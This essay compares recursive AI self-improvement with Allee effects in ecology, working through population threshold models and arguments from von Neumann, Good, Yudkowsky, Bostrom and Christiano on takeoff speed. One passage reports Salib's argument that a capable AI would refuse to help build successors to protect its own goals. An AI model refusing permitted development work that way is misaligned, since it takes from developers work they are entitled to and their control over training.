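# Does recursive self-improvement have a critical threshold? A test of the comparison with Allee effects

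## What is an Allee effect, and how does it create a critical threshold?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more. A model that writes some of the code for training its successor takes part in this process even when human engineers do most of the work. A recurring idea is that the process has a critical threshold, a level of capability below which self-improvement stalls and above which it keeps accelerating. Some animal populations have a similar threshold. They shrink below a critical size and grow above it, because their members do better when more of their kind are around. Ecologists call this tendency to do better in greater numbers an Allee effect, after the American zoologist Warder Clyde Allee (1885–1955). The question is whether recursive self-improvement has the same kind of threshold.

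### Growth per head

Most of the mathematics concerns a population's proportional growth rate, which is its growth divided by its size, or growth per head. A herd of 200 deer that gains 20 animals in a year has a rate of 0.1, while the same gain in a herd of 1,000 is a rate of 0.02. The rate is positive when births outnumber deaths and negative when deaths outnumber births.

As a population grows, its growth rate per animal ordinarily falls because the animals compete for food and nest sites. In the usual model, logistic growth, this rate falls in a straight line, r(1 − N/K), where N is the number of animals, r is the rate in an almost empty habitat, and K is the carrying capacity, the number at which births and deaths balance. The rate is therefore highest in the smallest populations. If a disaster leaves only a few animals, the population starts to recover at nearly the full rate r, so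 logistic growth has no threshold below which a small population shrinks.

Allee spent much of his career studying the harm that under-crowding can do. Schmidt (1957), in *Warder Clyde Allee*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, dates the start of this research to 1923 and describes its main result as the finding that many species suffer from under-crowding as well as from the more familiar over-crowding.

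The best-known demonstration is the goldfish experiment Allee described in *The Social Life of Animals* (1938). His laboratory put ten goldfish together in one litre of colloidal silver, a suspension of fine metal particles that poisons fish, and ten similar fish in a litre each at the same strength. It repeated the comparison until seven groups of ten and seventy isolated fish had died. The grouped fish lived 325 minutes longer on average, a difference that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand trials. They survived longer because goldfish secrete slime that turns silver into a less toxic form. Chemical analysis showed that almost all the silver had dropped out of suspension in the beakers with ten fish, but almost none had in the beakers with one.

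The famous goldfish experiment showed only that fish in a group lived longer. All of them died, so it did not show that a population could grow. Most of the protection came from dividing a fixed dose of silver among more fish. When ten fish faced ten times as much silver as a single fish, they had little or no advantage.

Another case in *The Social Life of Animals* comes closer to a critical threshold. Single bacteria failed to grow on a jelly containing gentian violet, a dye that poisons many bacteria, and only batches of thirty or more grew steadily. Dividing the dye among more bacteria cannot explain this, because thirty together bound at least two hundred times as much dye as one could neutralise alone, rather than thirty times as much.

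Positive density dependence is ecologists' term for a proportional growth rate that rises with population size. Poison is an unusual cause of it, and difficulty finding mates is a more common one. If males and females meet at random, the number of meetings grows with the square of the population, so the number of meetings per animal grows in proportion to the population. In a sparse population, many females go through a breeding season without a mate. Extra numbers help less once nearly every female finds one. A common formula for the fraction of females that mate is N/(N + θ), where N is the population size and θ is the size at which half of them mate. With θ = 10, half the females go unmated in a population of 10, compared with a tenth in a population of 90.

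Group defence affects the death rate rather than the birth rate. A predator that can eat at most five animals a day can kill half of a group of ten in a day, but only one in two hundred of a group of a thousand. Many species lower the risk further through their behaviour. Meerkats share lookout duty, and fish in a school confuse an attacker by moving together.

Crowding still limits growth in a species with an Allee effect. Growth per head usually rises with population size while companions are scarce, then falls once food or space runs short. Flour beetles show both effects. Adults eat their own eggs when they run into them, which happens more often in a crowded jar. But females also lay more eggs, and more fertile ones, when they mate often, as they do at higher densities. Reproduction per female is therefore highest at an intermediate density.

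### Parts of fitness, and the whole

A component Allee effect occurs when one part of an animal's fitness, such as its survival or mating success, improves as numbers increase. A demographic Allee effect occurs when the growth rate of the whole population increases with numbers. *Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves* explains that a demographic effect implies at least one component effect, but a component effect may not produce a demographic one, because losses in other parts of fitness can cancel the benefit.

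Suppose, as an invented example, that doubling the density of a sea urchin colony raises the share of eggs fertilised from 40 to 60 per cent, but food shortages cut the number of eggs per female from 100 to 60. Each female then produces 36 fertilised eggs instead of 40, and the denser colony grows more slowly per head. A biologist who measured only fertilisation would correctly report an Allee effect but could be wrong about how density affects the colony's growth. The goldfish experiment has the same limit because it measured survival time under poison, which is only one component of fitness.

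Demographic Allee effects can be weak or strong. In a weak Allee effect, growth per head is low in small populations and rises with population size, but it always stays above zero, so a small population grows slowly at first but keeps growing. In a strong Allee effect, growth per head is negative below a critical size. A population below that size shrinks, which leaves its members worse off and makes the population shrink proportionally faster. Only the strong effect has a threshold. Popular accounts often ignore this distinction and assume that any benefit of numbers implies a critical mass.

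### A model with a threshold

The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra wrote down the simplest model of the strong effect in 1938, apparently without knowing of Allee's work. He reasoned that births depend on meetings between the sexes, which multiply with the square of the population like collisions between molecules. Crowding gradually lowers the yield of each meeting, and deaths take a fixed share of the population. Growth per head is then −s + bN − aN², where s is the death rate, b measures the gain from meetings and a measures the damage from crowding. When company is valuable enough to outweigh the deaths over some range of sizes, the same model takes a form that puts the critical size in plain view:

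dN/dt = cN(N/Nc − 1)(1 − N/K)

The left side is the population's growth per unit of time. Nc is the critical size, K is the carrying capacity, and c sets the overall speed. For example, if c = 1, Nc = 20 and K = 100, growth per head is (N/20 − 1)(1 − N/100), which multiplies out to −1 + 0.06N − 0.0005N².

At N = 15 the first bracket is −0.25 and the second is 0.85, so growth per head is about −0.21 and the population shrinks at a rate of 21 per cent per unit of time. At N = 25 the brackets are 0.25 and 0.75, and growth per head is about +0.19. The species and its habitat are the same in both cases, so the change from decline to growth is due only to the ten extra animals.

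Growth is zero at population sizes of 0, 20 and 100. These are equilibria, or balance points, which Fadai and Simpson (2020) define in *Population Dynamics with Threshold Effects Give Rise to a Diverse Family* as densities at which the rate of change is zero. The balance point at 100 is stable, because a population of 105 shrinks back to 100 and a population of 95 grows back to it. Zero is also stable, because any population between 0 and 20 shrinks towards it. The balance point at 20 is unstable, because a population of 20 that loses one animal keeps shrinking, while one that gains an animal keeps growing. An unstable balance point like this is a level threshold, meaning a level below which the quantity falls and above which it grows.

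In the model, a population's distance from the threshold of 20 roughly doubles every 0.87 units of time while the population is still near it. Two populations that start at 19 and 21, a difference a field biologist could hardly detect, reach about 6 and 90 after 4.4 units.

### More deaths: the fold and hysteresis

If hunters take a constant fraction m of the population per unit of time, growth per head drops by m at every population size, so the humped curve moves down. The two sizes at which it crosses zero move towards each other, to 60 − √(1600 − 2000m) and 60 + √(1600 − 2000m).

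| Extra death rate m | Threshold | Upper stable population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.3 | about 28 | about 92 |
| 0.5 | about 36 | about 84 |
| 0.7 | about 46 | about 74 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 60 |
| above 0.8 | none | none |

Hunting therefore lowers the population that the habitat can support and raises the number below which the population dies out. Without hunting, a bad winter would have to kill 80 of 100 animals to cause extinction, but with hunting at m = 0.7, it would have to kill only 28 of 74.

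At m = 0.8 the stable and unstable balance points meet at 60 and vanish, which mathematicians call a fold. Above 0.8 the population shrinks at every size, so extinction is the only balance point left. A very small increase in m, from just under 0.8 to just over, therefore drives a population of about 60 animals to extinction. The decline may start slowly. The population takes about seventeen units of time to fall from 70 to 50 at m = 0.81, compared with about three at m = 0.9, so an observer could mistake a doomed population just past the fold for a fairly steady one.

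If the hunters then stop, the outcome depends on how many animals are left. A population of 30 recovers, because without hunting the threshold is back at 20, but a population of 15 keeps shrinking even without hunting. At an intermediate level of hunting, m = 0.3, a population that has never collapsed holds steady at about 92, while one that has collapsed to 25 dies out, even though the hunting and habitat are the same. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis, and it means that undoing the change that caused a shift does not undo the shift. To save the population of 15, someone would have to add animals, for instance by releasing six more after the hunting has ended.

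Extra deaths can also create a threshold where there was none. For example, a species with a weak Allee effect might have a per-capita growth rate of 0.2(1 + N/20)(1 − N/100), where N is the number of animals. The rate starts at 0.2 when the habitat is nearly empty, rises to 0.36 at 40 animals and falls to zero at 100, so even a very small population grows. An extra death rate of 0.1 slows growth but doesn't create a threshold. An extra death rate of 0.3 lowers the growth rate of the smallest populations to −0.1 but leaves it positive for medium-sized ones. The species then has a threshold at about 16 animals and a stable population of about 64. If the extra death rate is above 0.36, the population dies out from any starting size. Whether a population has a critical size therefore depends on both the species and its surroundings, and a species with a weak Allee effect in a protected reserve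 may have a threshold outside it.

*Designing a Resilient Allee-Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model* (2026) uses an equation in which this conversion takes no more than the slightest loss:

dx/dt = x²(1 − x) − ρx

Here x is the population density, scaled so that 1 is full, and ρ is the loss rate. When ρ is zero, growth per head is x(1 − x), which is positive at every density between 0 and 1. When ρ is above zero, growth per head near x = 0 is about −ρ, so even a small loss rate creates a threshold below which the population shrinks. This threshold starts near zero and rises with ρ. At ρ = 0.16, the threshold is a density of 0.2 and the upper stable state is 0.8. The threshold and the upper stable state meet at a density of 0.5 when ρ = 1/4, which is the fold.

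### Newcomers

Now suppose that h animals also arrive from elsewhere per unit of time, whatever the size of the population. In the worked example with no hunting, two arrivals per unit of time lower the threshold from 20 animals to about 17. A population below the threshold no longer dies out, but the arrivals are too few to carry it over, so it settles at between two and three animals. This stalled state is arguably closer than extinction to what people mean when they talk about AI progress stalling while human researchers carry on.

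A high enough rate of arrivals removes the threshold altogether. Without arrivals, the population shrinks fastest when it has between nine and ten animals, losing about 4.5 per unit of time. If arrivals exceed that rate, the population grows at every size below the upper stable point, and even an empty habitat fills up. The animals still do better in company, but the steady arrivals make up for the losses that occur when there are too few of them. Conservation agencies rely on much the same arithmetic when they release animals year after year into a population that cannot yet sustain itself.

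### Chance

Real populations also have good and bad years, and a population of 21 can easily lose three animals to a storm. Dennis (2002), in *Allee effects in stochastic populations*, combined Allee effects with random variation. According to his summary of the work, *What Minimal Numbers Are Necessary for a Species to Maintain Itself*, the threshold remains as a steep change in the probability that a population falls to some low size before it reaches some high size. When this probability is plotted against the starting size, the curve has an inflection point, where it switches from bending one way to bending the other, exactly at the unstable balance point of the model without chance.

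The reason takes only a line of calculus. Write u(n) for the probability that a population of size n falls to the low size first. If the population moves in many small random steps, with average growth μ(n) and variance v(n), then

½v(n)u″(n) + μ(n)u′(n) = 0

A larger starting population always lowers the risk, so the slope u′ is negative. This gives the curvature u″ the same sign as μ, the average growth. Both change sign at the threshold, so the curve has its inflection there. The variance affects how steep the curve is at that point but not where the point lies. As Dennis pointed out, the result therefore holds for any type of random fluctuation, whether from the weather or from the luck of individual births and deaths.

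Random fluctuations in growth blur the threshold. Suppose growth per head in the worked example fluctuates with a variance of 0.2 per unit of time, and a population counts as established if it reaches 60 animals before falling to 5. The chance of success is then about 2 per cent from a start of 10 animals, 14 per cent from 15, 38 per cent from 20, 63 per cent from 25 and 81 per cent from 30. The chance climbs fastest around 20, as the theory requires, although it is still below 50 per cent there. Some populations that start above the threshold fail and some that start below it succeed, so a single case would be weak evidence of where the threshold is.

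Small populations can die out through bad luck even when their members gain nothing from company, and this risk is easily confused with an Allee effect. Suppose a species has no Allee effect and averages 1.2 births for every death. A line that starts with N animals dies out with probability (1/1.2)^N: about 83 per cent for one animal, 40 per cent for five, 16 per cent for ten and 3 per cent for twenty. The risk falls smoothly, with each additional founder helping a little less than the one before, and there is no population size at which the odds suddenly change. Dennis concluded more generally that chance in individual births and deaths produces no such threshold without an Allee effect, so the failure of most small founding groups is poor evidence of a critical size.

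Bad years can also create a threshold where there was none. *Pushed beyond the brink* (2014) shows that environmental randomness can turn a weak Allee effect into a strong one. Long-run growth depends on the product of the yearly growth factors, and bad years lower a product more than they lower an average. Suppose a very sparse population multiplies by 1.5 in a good year and by 0.6 in a bad one, with equal odds. The average factor is 1.05, but one good year and one bad year together multiply the population by 0.9, so it shrinks over time. At a higher density, where having more individuals nearby adds 0.1 to both factors, the two years together multiply it by 1.12, so it grows. If every year were average, the population would grow at both densities, but the variation between years creates a critical density between them.

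### The comparison with AI

For AI, capability takes the place of numbers, and the comparison then makes three claims that people often run together.

One claim is that better AI systems raise the proportional rate at which AI improves. This is positive density dependence, which does not by itself imply a critical threshold. A population with a weak Allee effect also grows faster per head as it gets larger, but it can grow even when it starts very small.

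A stronger claim is that progress stops below some level of capability. This requires losses to exceed gains at low capability. In every model above, the losses are animal deaths. It is much less obvious what would make AI capability shrink if research paused, so anyone who expects a stall has to identify a source of loss. They also have to explain why human researchers, who improve AI whatever its level, would not offset those losses the way steady immigration offsets deaths.

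Another claim is that crossing the level is hard to undo, but how hard varies even where a threshold exists. The unhunted population of 100 in the worked example stays above its threshold unless a disaster kills 80 animals or hunters keep their take above 0.8. At m = 0.79, the same species has a threshold of about 56 and an upper stable population of about 64, so losing ten animals would undo the crossing. Evidence that AI research is accelerating supports the claim about speed, but it doesn't show whether weaker systems would have stalled or how large a setback would push stronger ones back below any threshold.

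## Who has argued that self-improvement has a critical point, and who denies it?

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design early electronic computers, proposed in lectures in 1949 that machines need a minimum complexity before they can build anything better than themselves. He started from a contradiction. A machine that builds another must hold a complete description of it and the means to follow that description, so complexity should fall with each generation. Machine tools fit this pattern, since they are more complicated than the parts they make. Yet living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods their descendants have become more complex.

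Von Neumann concluded that there must be a critical size below which a machine can build only machines simpler than itself. Above that size, it can build machines as complex as itself or more so, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, for machines made from a dozen or two kinds of simple component. He also admitted that the claim would stay vague until someone defined complexity properly.

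To show that reproduction without loss was possible, von Neumann designed a machine with a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape describing all three. The controller first has the copier duplicate the tape. The constructor then follows one copy to build a new machine, and the controller attaches the other copy to it. The offspring has everything its parent had, including the ability to reproduce, because the copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it.

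Von Neumann's design proves that some machines can reproduce without getting simpler, but it doesn't prove that every smaller machine must fail. Computer scientists later made much simpler self-copying patterns by dropping the requirement that the constructor be able to build anything a tape describes. His claim still has almost the form of a strong Allee effect, with complexity in place of population size and the complexity lost in building each generation in place of deaths. The main difference is that complexity above his critical size can grow but doesn't have to.

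### Chain reactions

In 1950 Alan Turing was answering Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On that view, he wrote, an idea put into a machine has some effect and then dies away, like a neutron entering an atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor) that is too small. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were supercritical and could turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical but left the question open, and he said the passage was not a convincing argument.

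Suppose each idea leads on average to k further ideas. If k is below 1, one idea leads to an average total of 1/(1 − k) ideas, including itself. That is two ideas at k = 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. At k = 1 the total has no limit. This value of k is a feedback threshold, the strength of feedback at which gains begin to amplify rather than fade. Unlike a population below its critical size, a mind below this threshold need not decline, because it keeps the ideas it has already had.

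I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, applied the chain reaction to intelligence. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good named a level high enough to start the explosion, but he did not argue that less capable machines would stall.

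His argument also needs a premise about the size of the later steps, because each improvement might make the next one harder to find. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied this premise with his "proportionality thesis", which holds that within some class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as the central open question, asking how much cognitive ability an AI gains when it applies its existing ability to improving itself.

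His illustration is the first pile to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the pile down. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. Without those, each neutron would have led to 0.9946 new ones. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth above the threshold therefore depends on how long each round of feedback takes and how strong it is. Rounds would be much shorter for an AI that could rewrite its own software than for one that had to wait for new chip factories.

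Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI. Self-improvement may fizzle because returns fall too quickly. For example, if work w yields an improvement of only log(w) and the AI reinvests it, then starting from w = 1,000 the improvement is 6.908 in the first round and 6.915 in the second, and it barely changes after that. If the multiplication factor is slightly above 1, AI growth resembles the steady compounding of the world economy. If it is well above 1 and the rounds are short, AI growth explodes. He warns that he uses the comparison with a nuclear pile to introduce the question, not to argue that AI will behave the same way.

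He also treats the threshold as a level of capability, asking how capable an AI must be to start an explosion. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, which suggests that a fairly unintelligent process can succeed if it searches long enough. On the other hand, running an optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) repeatedly on itself does not set off runaway growth, and mice could hardly do better than chance at redesigning mice. He proposes an upper limit of an AI equivalent to many fast copies of von Neumann working in parallel. His own estimate falls somewhere in between, and he says it rests mostly on ignorance.

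If the required level is high, human scientists have to keep improving the AI until it can do computer science about as well as they can. Their work can raise it to that level, just as enough newcomers each year can raise an animal population past its critical size. The AI contributes little until then, but its capability does not fall. Yudkowsky's version therefore allows for a point where AI takes over its own improvement, without implying that progress stops before it.

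The philosopher Nick Bostrom named such a point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His "crossover" is the stage at which a system's own work contributes more to its improvement than all the work other people put into it. He treated the rate of improvement as the effort applied, divided by the difficulty of making progress. In the simplest case, with constant difficulty R, constant human effort H and AI effort equal to the AI's capability I, this gives

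dI/dt = (H + I)/R

The growth curve has no abrupt change at the crossover, where I = H. The proportional growth rate is (1 + H/I)/R, which is 3/R when capability is half of H, 2/R at the crossover and 1.5/R at twice H. Capability grows at every level, but the proportional rate keeps falling. That rate rises only if the difficulty falls quickly enough as capability increases, which is a separate assumption. Passing the crossover means that the project would keep more than half its speed if the humans stopped work. Bostrom's crossover therefore marks a degree of independence from human help, and a system could pass it without having been stalled before or running away afterwards.

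### A threshold of self-description

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that introspection would play the part of von Neumann's tape in AI. By introspection they mean a computational ability rather than self-awareness. An introspective program can recover its own complete code, simulate that code for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and write a modified version. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this ability.

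A theorem published by the logician Stephen Kleene in 1938 shows that such programs exist in principle. For any procedure f that turns one program into another and always finishes, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e), the program that f produces from e. If f means "simulate this program for T steps, evaluate it and modify it", then e does all this to itself. The simulation is limited to T steps because some programs never stop, and without a limit f would never finish on them. The theorem also guarantees that some programs print their own text.

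The main result of Zhang and colleagues concerns programs that can edit any part of themselves in any way. They argue that any such finite program must contain a body, a coded description of the whole body and an interpreter that expands the description. Their proof uses the edit that changes nothing. To make this edit, the program must write out its entire code, so it needs access to all of it. A finite text cannot contain a full literal copy of itself as one of its parts, so the program must store a description and rebuild the code from that.

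The proof assumes that the program computes its own changes, which rules out random mutation, and that nothing outside supplies the program with its own code. A program that can read its own file from a disk needs no internal description. The authors accept this exception but count such a system as below the threshold because it depends on outside support. Real AI development falls largely within the exception, since engineers can give an AI system the code that trained it and the files that hold its learned parameters, and the system can propose changes to both. The theorem therefore doesn't show that AI systems working in a laboratory need introspection to help build better ones.

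Zhang and colleagues also present a theorem in the other direction, that an introspective program can reach any other program through a finite series of self-modifications. Their proof goes through all possible texts in order of length and introduces whatever modification rule it needs. But they define a step as the program applying the rule stored in its own code, and a program whose stored rule is "change nothing" never changes, so the result holds only if someone is free to choose the rules. Even then, the programs it can reach include worse ones, so the ability to change anything does not imply improvement.

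Another theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it meets a given standard of performance. Human engineers face the same limit, but they still improve software by testing particular programs on particular tasks.

None of these theorems contains a level of capability at which growth changes from negative to positive. The authors say that introspection does not guarantee steady gains, and they leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual. They base their view that current models are below the threshold partly on experiments in which models' attempts to correct themselves soon stop helping. They also discuss model collapse, the deterioration of models trained on earlier models' output. But by their account, it would harm even a system with a perfect model of itself, so it cannot be evidence for a threshold of introspection.

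### The argument for a gradual approach

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a summary of the threshold view by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the view's best-known critic. In his summary, some systems "fizzle out" after a few improvements, while others keep finding more and more without help.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anybody builds AI that is excellent at it. The mediocre system would already be valuable enough to change the world, so people would see the transition as it happened. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his resulting prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He still put the chance of a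 fast takeoff at about one in three.

Supporters of a threshold respond by comparing chimpanzees with humans. The two species share most of their DNA, yet only humans build rockets, which *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* presents as a hint that general intelligence becomes far more powerful once the last component is in place. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, whereas engineers try to make AI useful at every stage and so should find partial versions of that ability early. His reply weakens the comparison but does not refute it, since engineers cannot build a partial version if none exists. The comparison is also about a jump in ability, and it provides little evidence about a loop of self-improvement because no early human redesigned a brain and then used it to design a better one.

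The gradualist premise can be true even if there is a threshold. In the worked population example, growth per head passes smoothly through zero at the critical size, yet populations just below that size die out and those just above it fill their habitat. Similarly, if a chain reaction starts with a million neutrons and each produces 0.999 successors on average, about 45 neutrons are left after 10,000 generations. With 1.001 successors each, there are about 22 billion. A tiny design improvement could raise the factor from 0.999 to 1.001, and the slightly worse version would have come first, as the premise says.

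The same arithmetic supports Christiano's view that there would be warning. At a multiplication factor of 1.001, neutrons take almost 700 generations to double in number, so a system that drifts slowly across the threshold starts to grow slowly. The crossing would surprise people only if rounds of improvement were very short or a single advance carried the system well past the critical point. In a 2022 exchange, Christiano said that feedback would probably exceed the critical strength well before any takeoff, with progress slow at first but accelerating. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore mostly about how fast AI will move past the threshold and how much it will have changed the world by then.

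Other sceptics doubt that feedback will ever become strong enough for self-improvement to run away. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that each improvement will probably take more effort than the last, so the loop may converge instead. *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. Neither position requires AI to get worse at low capability, because a loop with diminishing returns can produce smaller and smaller gains without producing a loss. Researchers use mathematical models of AI research to try to estimate how quickly those returns fall.

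Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, predicts a stall for a different reason. A capable AI would recognise that an improved successor might have different goals and might destroy it, the same danger that humans fear from AI. It would therefore avoid improving itself until it had solved alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals its maker intends. AI ability would then plateau at roughly human level, though weaker systems that could not recognise the danger might keep improving. This is nearly the reverse of an Allee effect, in which it is the smallest populations that struggle to grow. Salib adds that progress will pause only if AI systems get what they want. As long as people decide which models to train, a reluctant AI can slow progress only by refusing to help.

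### Skills that decay in small populations

Anthropology offers a model of human knowledge in which skills do decline below a critical size. Joseph Henrich, an American anthropologist, published it in 2004 to explain how a society could lose technology it once had. In each generation, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but errors vary, and occasionally a learner does better than the teacher. A larger population has more learners and so more chances of such a success. The average change in skill per generation is

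−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much the copies vary. The logarithm appears because the best of N attempts improves more slowly as N grows. Skill holds steady at a critical population of N = e^(α/β − 0.577). This is about 616 if α is seven times β, and about 1,670 if the skill is harder to copy and α is eight times β. A small group can therefore keep simple skills while losing difficult ones.

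This model includes a source of loss, which most arguments about AI lack. But its threshold is a number of people, and the model takes the population as given. Skill rises or falls at a rate that does not depend on the current level of skill. Something like an Allee effect would arise only if skill also increased the population, for example because better tools fed more people. A society whose tools supported too few learners would then lose skill, support even fewer people and decline further.

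Henrich's evidence came from Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had roughly 4,000 people and one of the simplest toolkits on record, about two dozen items. The Tasmanians had no bone tools and did not catch fish. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones in older layers, but both disappear between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago. Henrich argued that isolation had reduced the number of people who could learn from one another below the critical size needed to maintain their harder skills.

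The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that the Tasmanian toolkit was adequate for the way people lived there. He argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends on their environment and how often they move, not on the size of their population. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues also questioned whether people learn by copying the single best expert, and they found the archaeological evidence for an effect of population size weak. The timing is another problem, because the losses came thousands of years after the sea had isolated the island.

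In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found better support for an effect of population size when they compared ten societies in Oceania. Larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. This is evidence that a larger population helps, but a weak effect with no critical size would produce the same pattern.

Even if Henrich was right about Tasmania, the copying errors he blamed for the loss of skills apply only partly to AI. A human apprentice has to reconstruct a skill by watching an expert, but a computer can copy a trained model exactly, any number of times. Similar errors arise only when a new model learns from an older model's output instead of from its parameters.

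## Do models of AI research contain a level below which progress stalls?

Models of AI research usually start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. The equation has a counterpart for every term in a model of a population with an Allee effect except the one for deaths, so progress in these models can slow down but never stop.

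### From animals to software

The software level, S, takes the place of animal numbers. It measures how much AI capability a fixed amount of computing yields, so it rises when algorithms improve but not when a laboratory buys more chips. For example, S doubles if a new training method lets a laboratory match its previous model with half the computing.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) applies Jones's equation to a laboratory where people and AI systems share the research. In the simplest case, total research labour is H + bS^η, where H is human labour and bS^η is AI labour. The value of b depends on how many chips the laboratory sets aside to run AI researchers, and η is the percentage by which AI labour grows when S rises by 1 per cent. AI labour grows because better software lets the same chips do more research. Tadepalli compares this growth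 to population growth.

Doubling the labour multiplies research output by 2^λ, where λ is 1 if nobody duplicates anybody else's work and less than 1 otherwise. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as S rises. Choosing the unit of time to remove a constant, and adding a loss term m that Tadepalli's model does not have, gives

dS/dt = (H + bS^η)^λ · S^(1 − β) − mS

Dividing by S gives the proportional growth rate:

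g = (H + bS^η)^λ · S^(−β) − m

| Population | AI research | In the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of animals | Software level | S |
| Births | Research output | the whole first term |
| Benefit of company | AI labour | bS^η |
| Crowding | Harder ideas | S^(−β) |
| Immigrants | Human researchers | H |
| Deaths | Losses of software level | m |

Crowding is only loosely comparable to ideas getting harder to find. AI researchers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data, and they can find each idea only once. Crowding in a habitat eases when the population shrinks, and in the equation research likewise becomes easier if S falls. That is about right if researchers have to work out a lost method from scratch, but if they remember the method, they would recover faster than the equation predicts.

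Human researchers play the role of immigrants, which protect a small population through what ecologists call the rescue effect. *Empirical Evidence for the Rescue Effect from a Natural Microcosm* traces the idea to work by Brown and Kodric-Brown almost fifty years earlier. A steady flow of immigrants adds the same number of animals each year, whereas a fixed team of researchers adds more to S when S is higher, as long as β is below 1. But both contributions shrink as a proportion of the total as it grows.

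### Growth without losses

Suppose for now that m is zero, and let a be the share of research labour that AI supplies. When S rises by 1 per cent, AI labour rises by η per cent. Total labour rises by only aη per cent, because the human part stays the same, and research output rises by λaη per cent. Harder ideas take back β per cent. The growth rate therefore rises with S only if

λaη > β, which means a > β/(λη) = 1/r

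Here r = λη/β is the returns to research, the number of times AI's research capacity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use this number to judge whether AI that has fully automated its own research would keep accelerating.

Growth slows until AI supplies a share 1/r of the research labour, then speeds up. That share is 50 per cent if r is 2 and 80 per cent if r is 1.25. Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 would put it at 93 per cent. If r is 1 or less, growth never speeds up, because AI cannot supply more than 100 per cent of the labour.

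For example, if λ = η = 1, β = 0.5, b = 0.1 and H = 1, then r = 2 and growth before losses is 1/√S + 0.1√S. These parameter values make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates from real AI research. Growth before losses falls from 1.10 at S = 1 to a low of 0.63 at S = 10, where AI and people each supply half the labour, then rises back to 1.10 at S = 100.

Growth slows at this low point but does not stop, so the low point is not a critical level, though an observer could easily mistake it for one. In the example, growth drops by four fifths between the time when AI supplies 1 per cent of the labour and the time when it supplies half. At the bottom, S is still growing by 63 per cent per unit of time, and a laboratory that fell back from S = 11 to S = 9 would climb again. Without m, there is no level threshold for any values of the parameters, because the growth rate is a product of positive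 numbers and never reaches zero.

The result holds even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which AI systems do all the research and each doubling of their efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before. The doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5. They call this a "fizzle", but ten such doublings would improve efficiency roughly a thousandfold in about 19 years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses "fizzling out" for a growth rate that falls as the technology keeps improving.

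Without human researchers, growth in the worked example would be 0.1√S, which is close to zero at low S and rises with S. This is the pattern of a weak Allee effect. With human researchers, growth is fastest at the lowest levels of S, where the easy ideas are still available and a small gain is a large proportion of the total. Human help therefore hides the benefit AI gets from its own capability until AI does a large share of the research.

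### Can AI replace people one for one?

Adding H to bS^η assumes that a unit of AI labour can replace a unit of human labour in any part of the research. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's full model divides research into tasks that must all be done, and AI can do only some of them. Simply adding AI labour to human labour is correct once the share of tasks that AI can do is at least as large as its share of total labour. If AI supplies nine tenths of the labour but can do only half the tasks, the other half must be done by the remaining tenth, which is human, and this slows the research. Until AI can do enough of the tasks, the simple equation overestimates growth and may underestimate the length of the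 slow stretch. It also leaves out the computing that experiments use and the months it can take to train a new model.

These omissions alone don't create a stall, because people could always set the AI systems aside and do every task themselves. Growth before losses would then still be at least H^λ · S^(−β).

### What could stand for deaths?

As long as people and chips keep working, progress can stall only if something makes S fall. One test is whether a given amount of computing would yield less capability a year from now if all research stopped.

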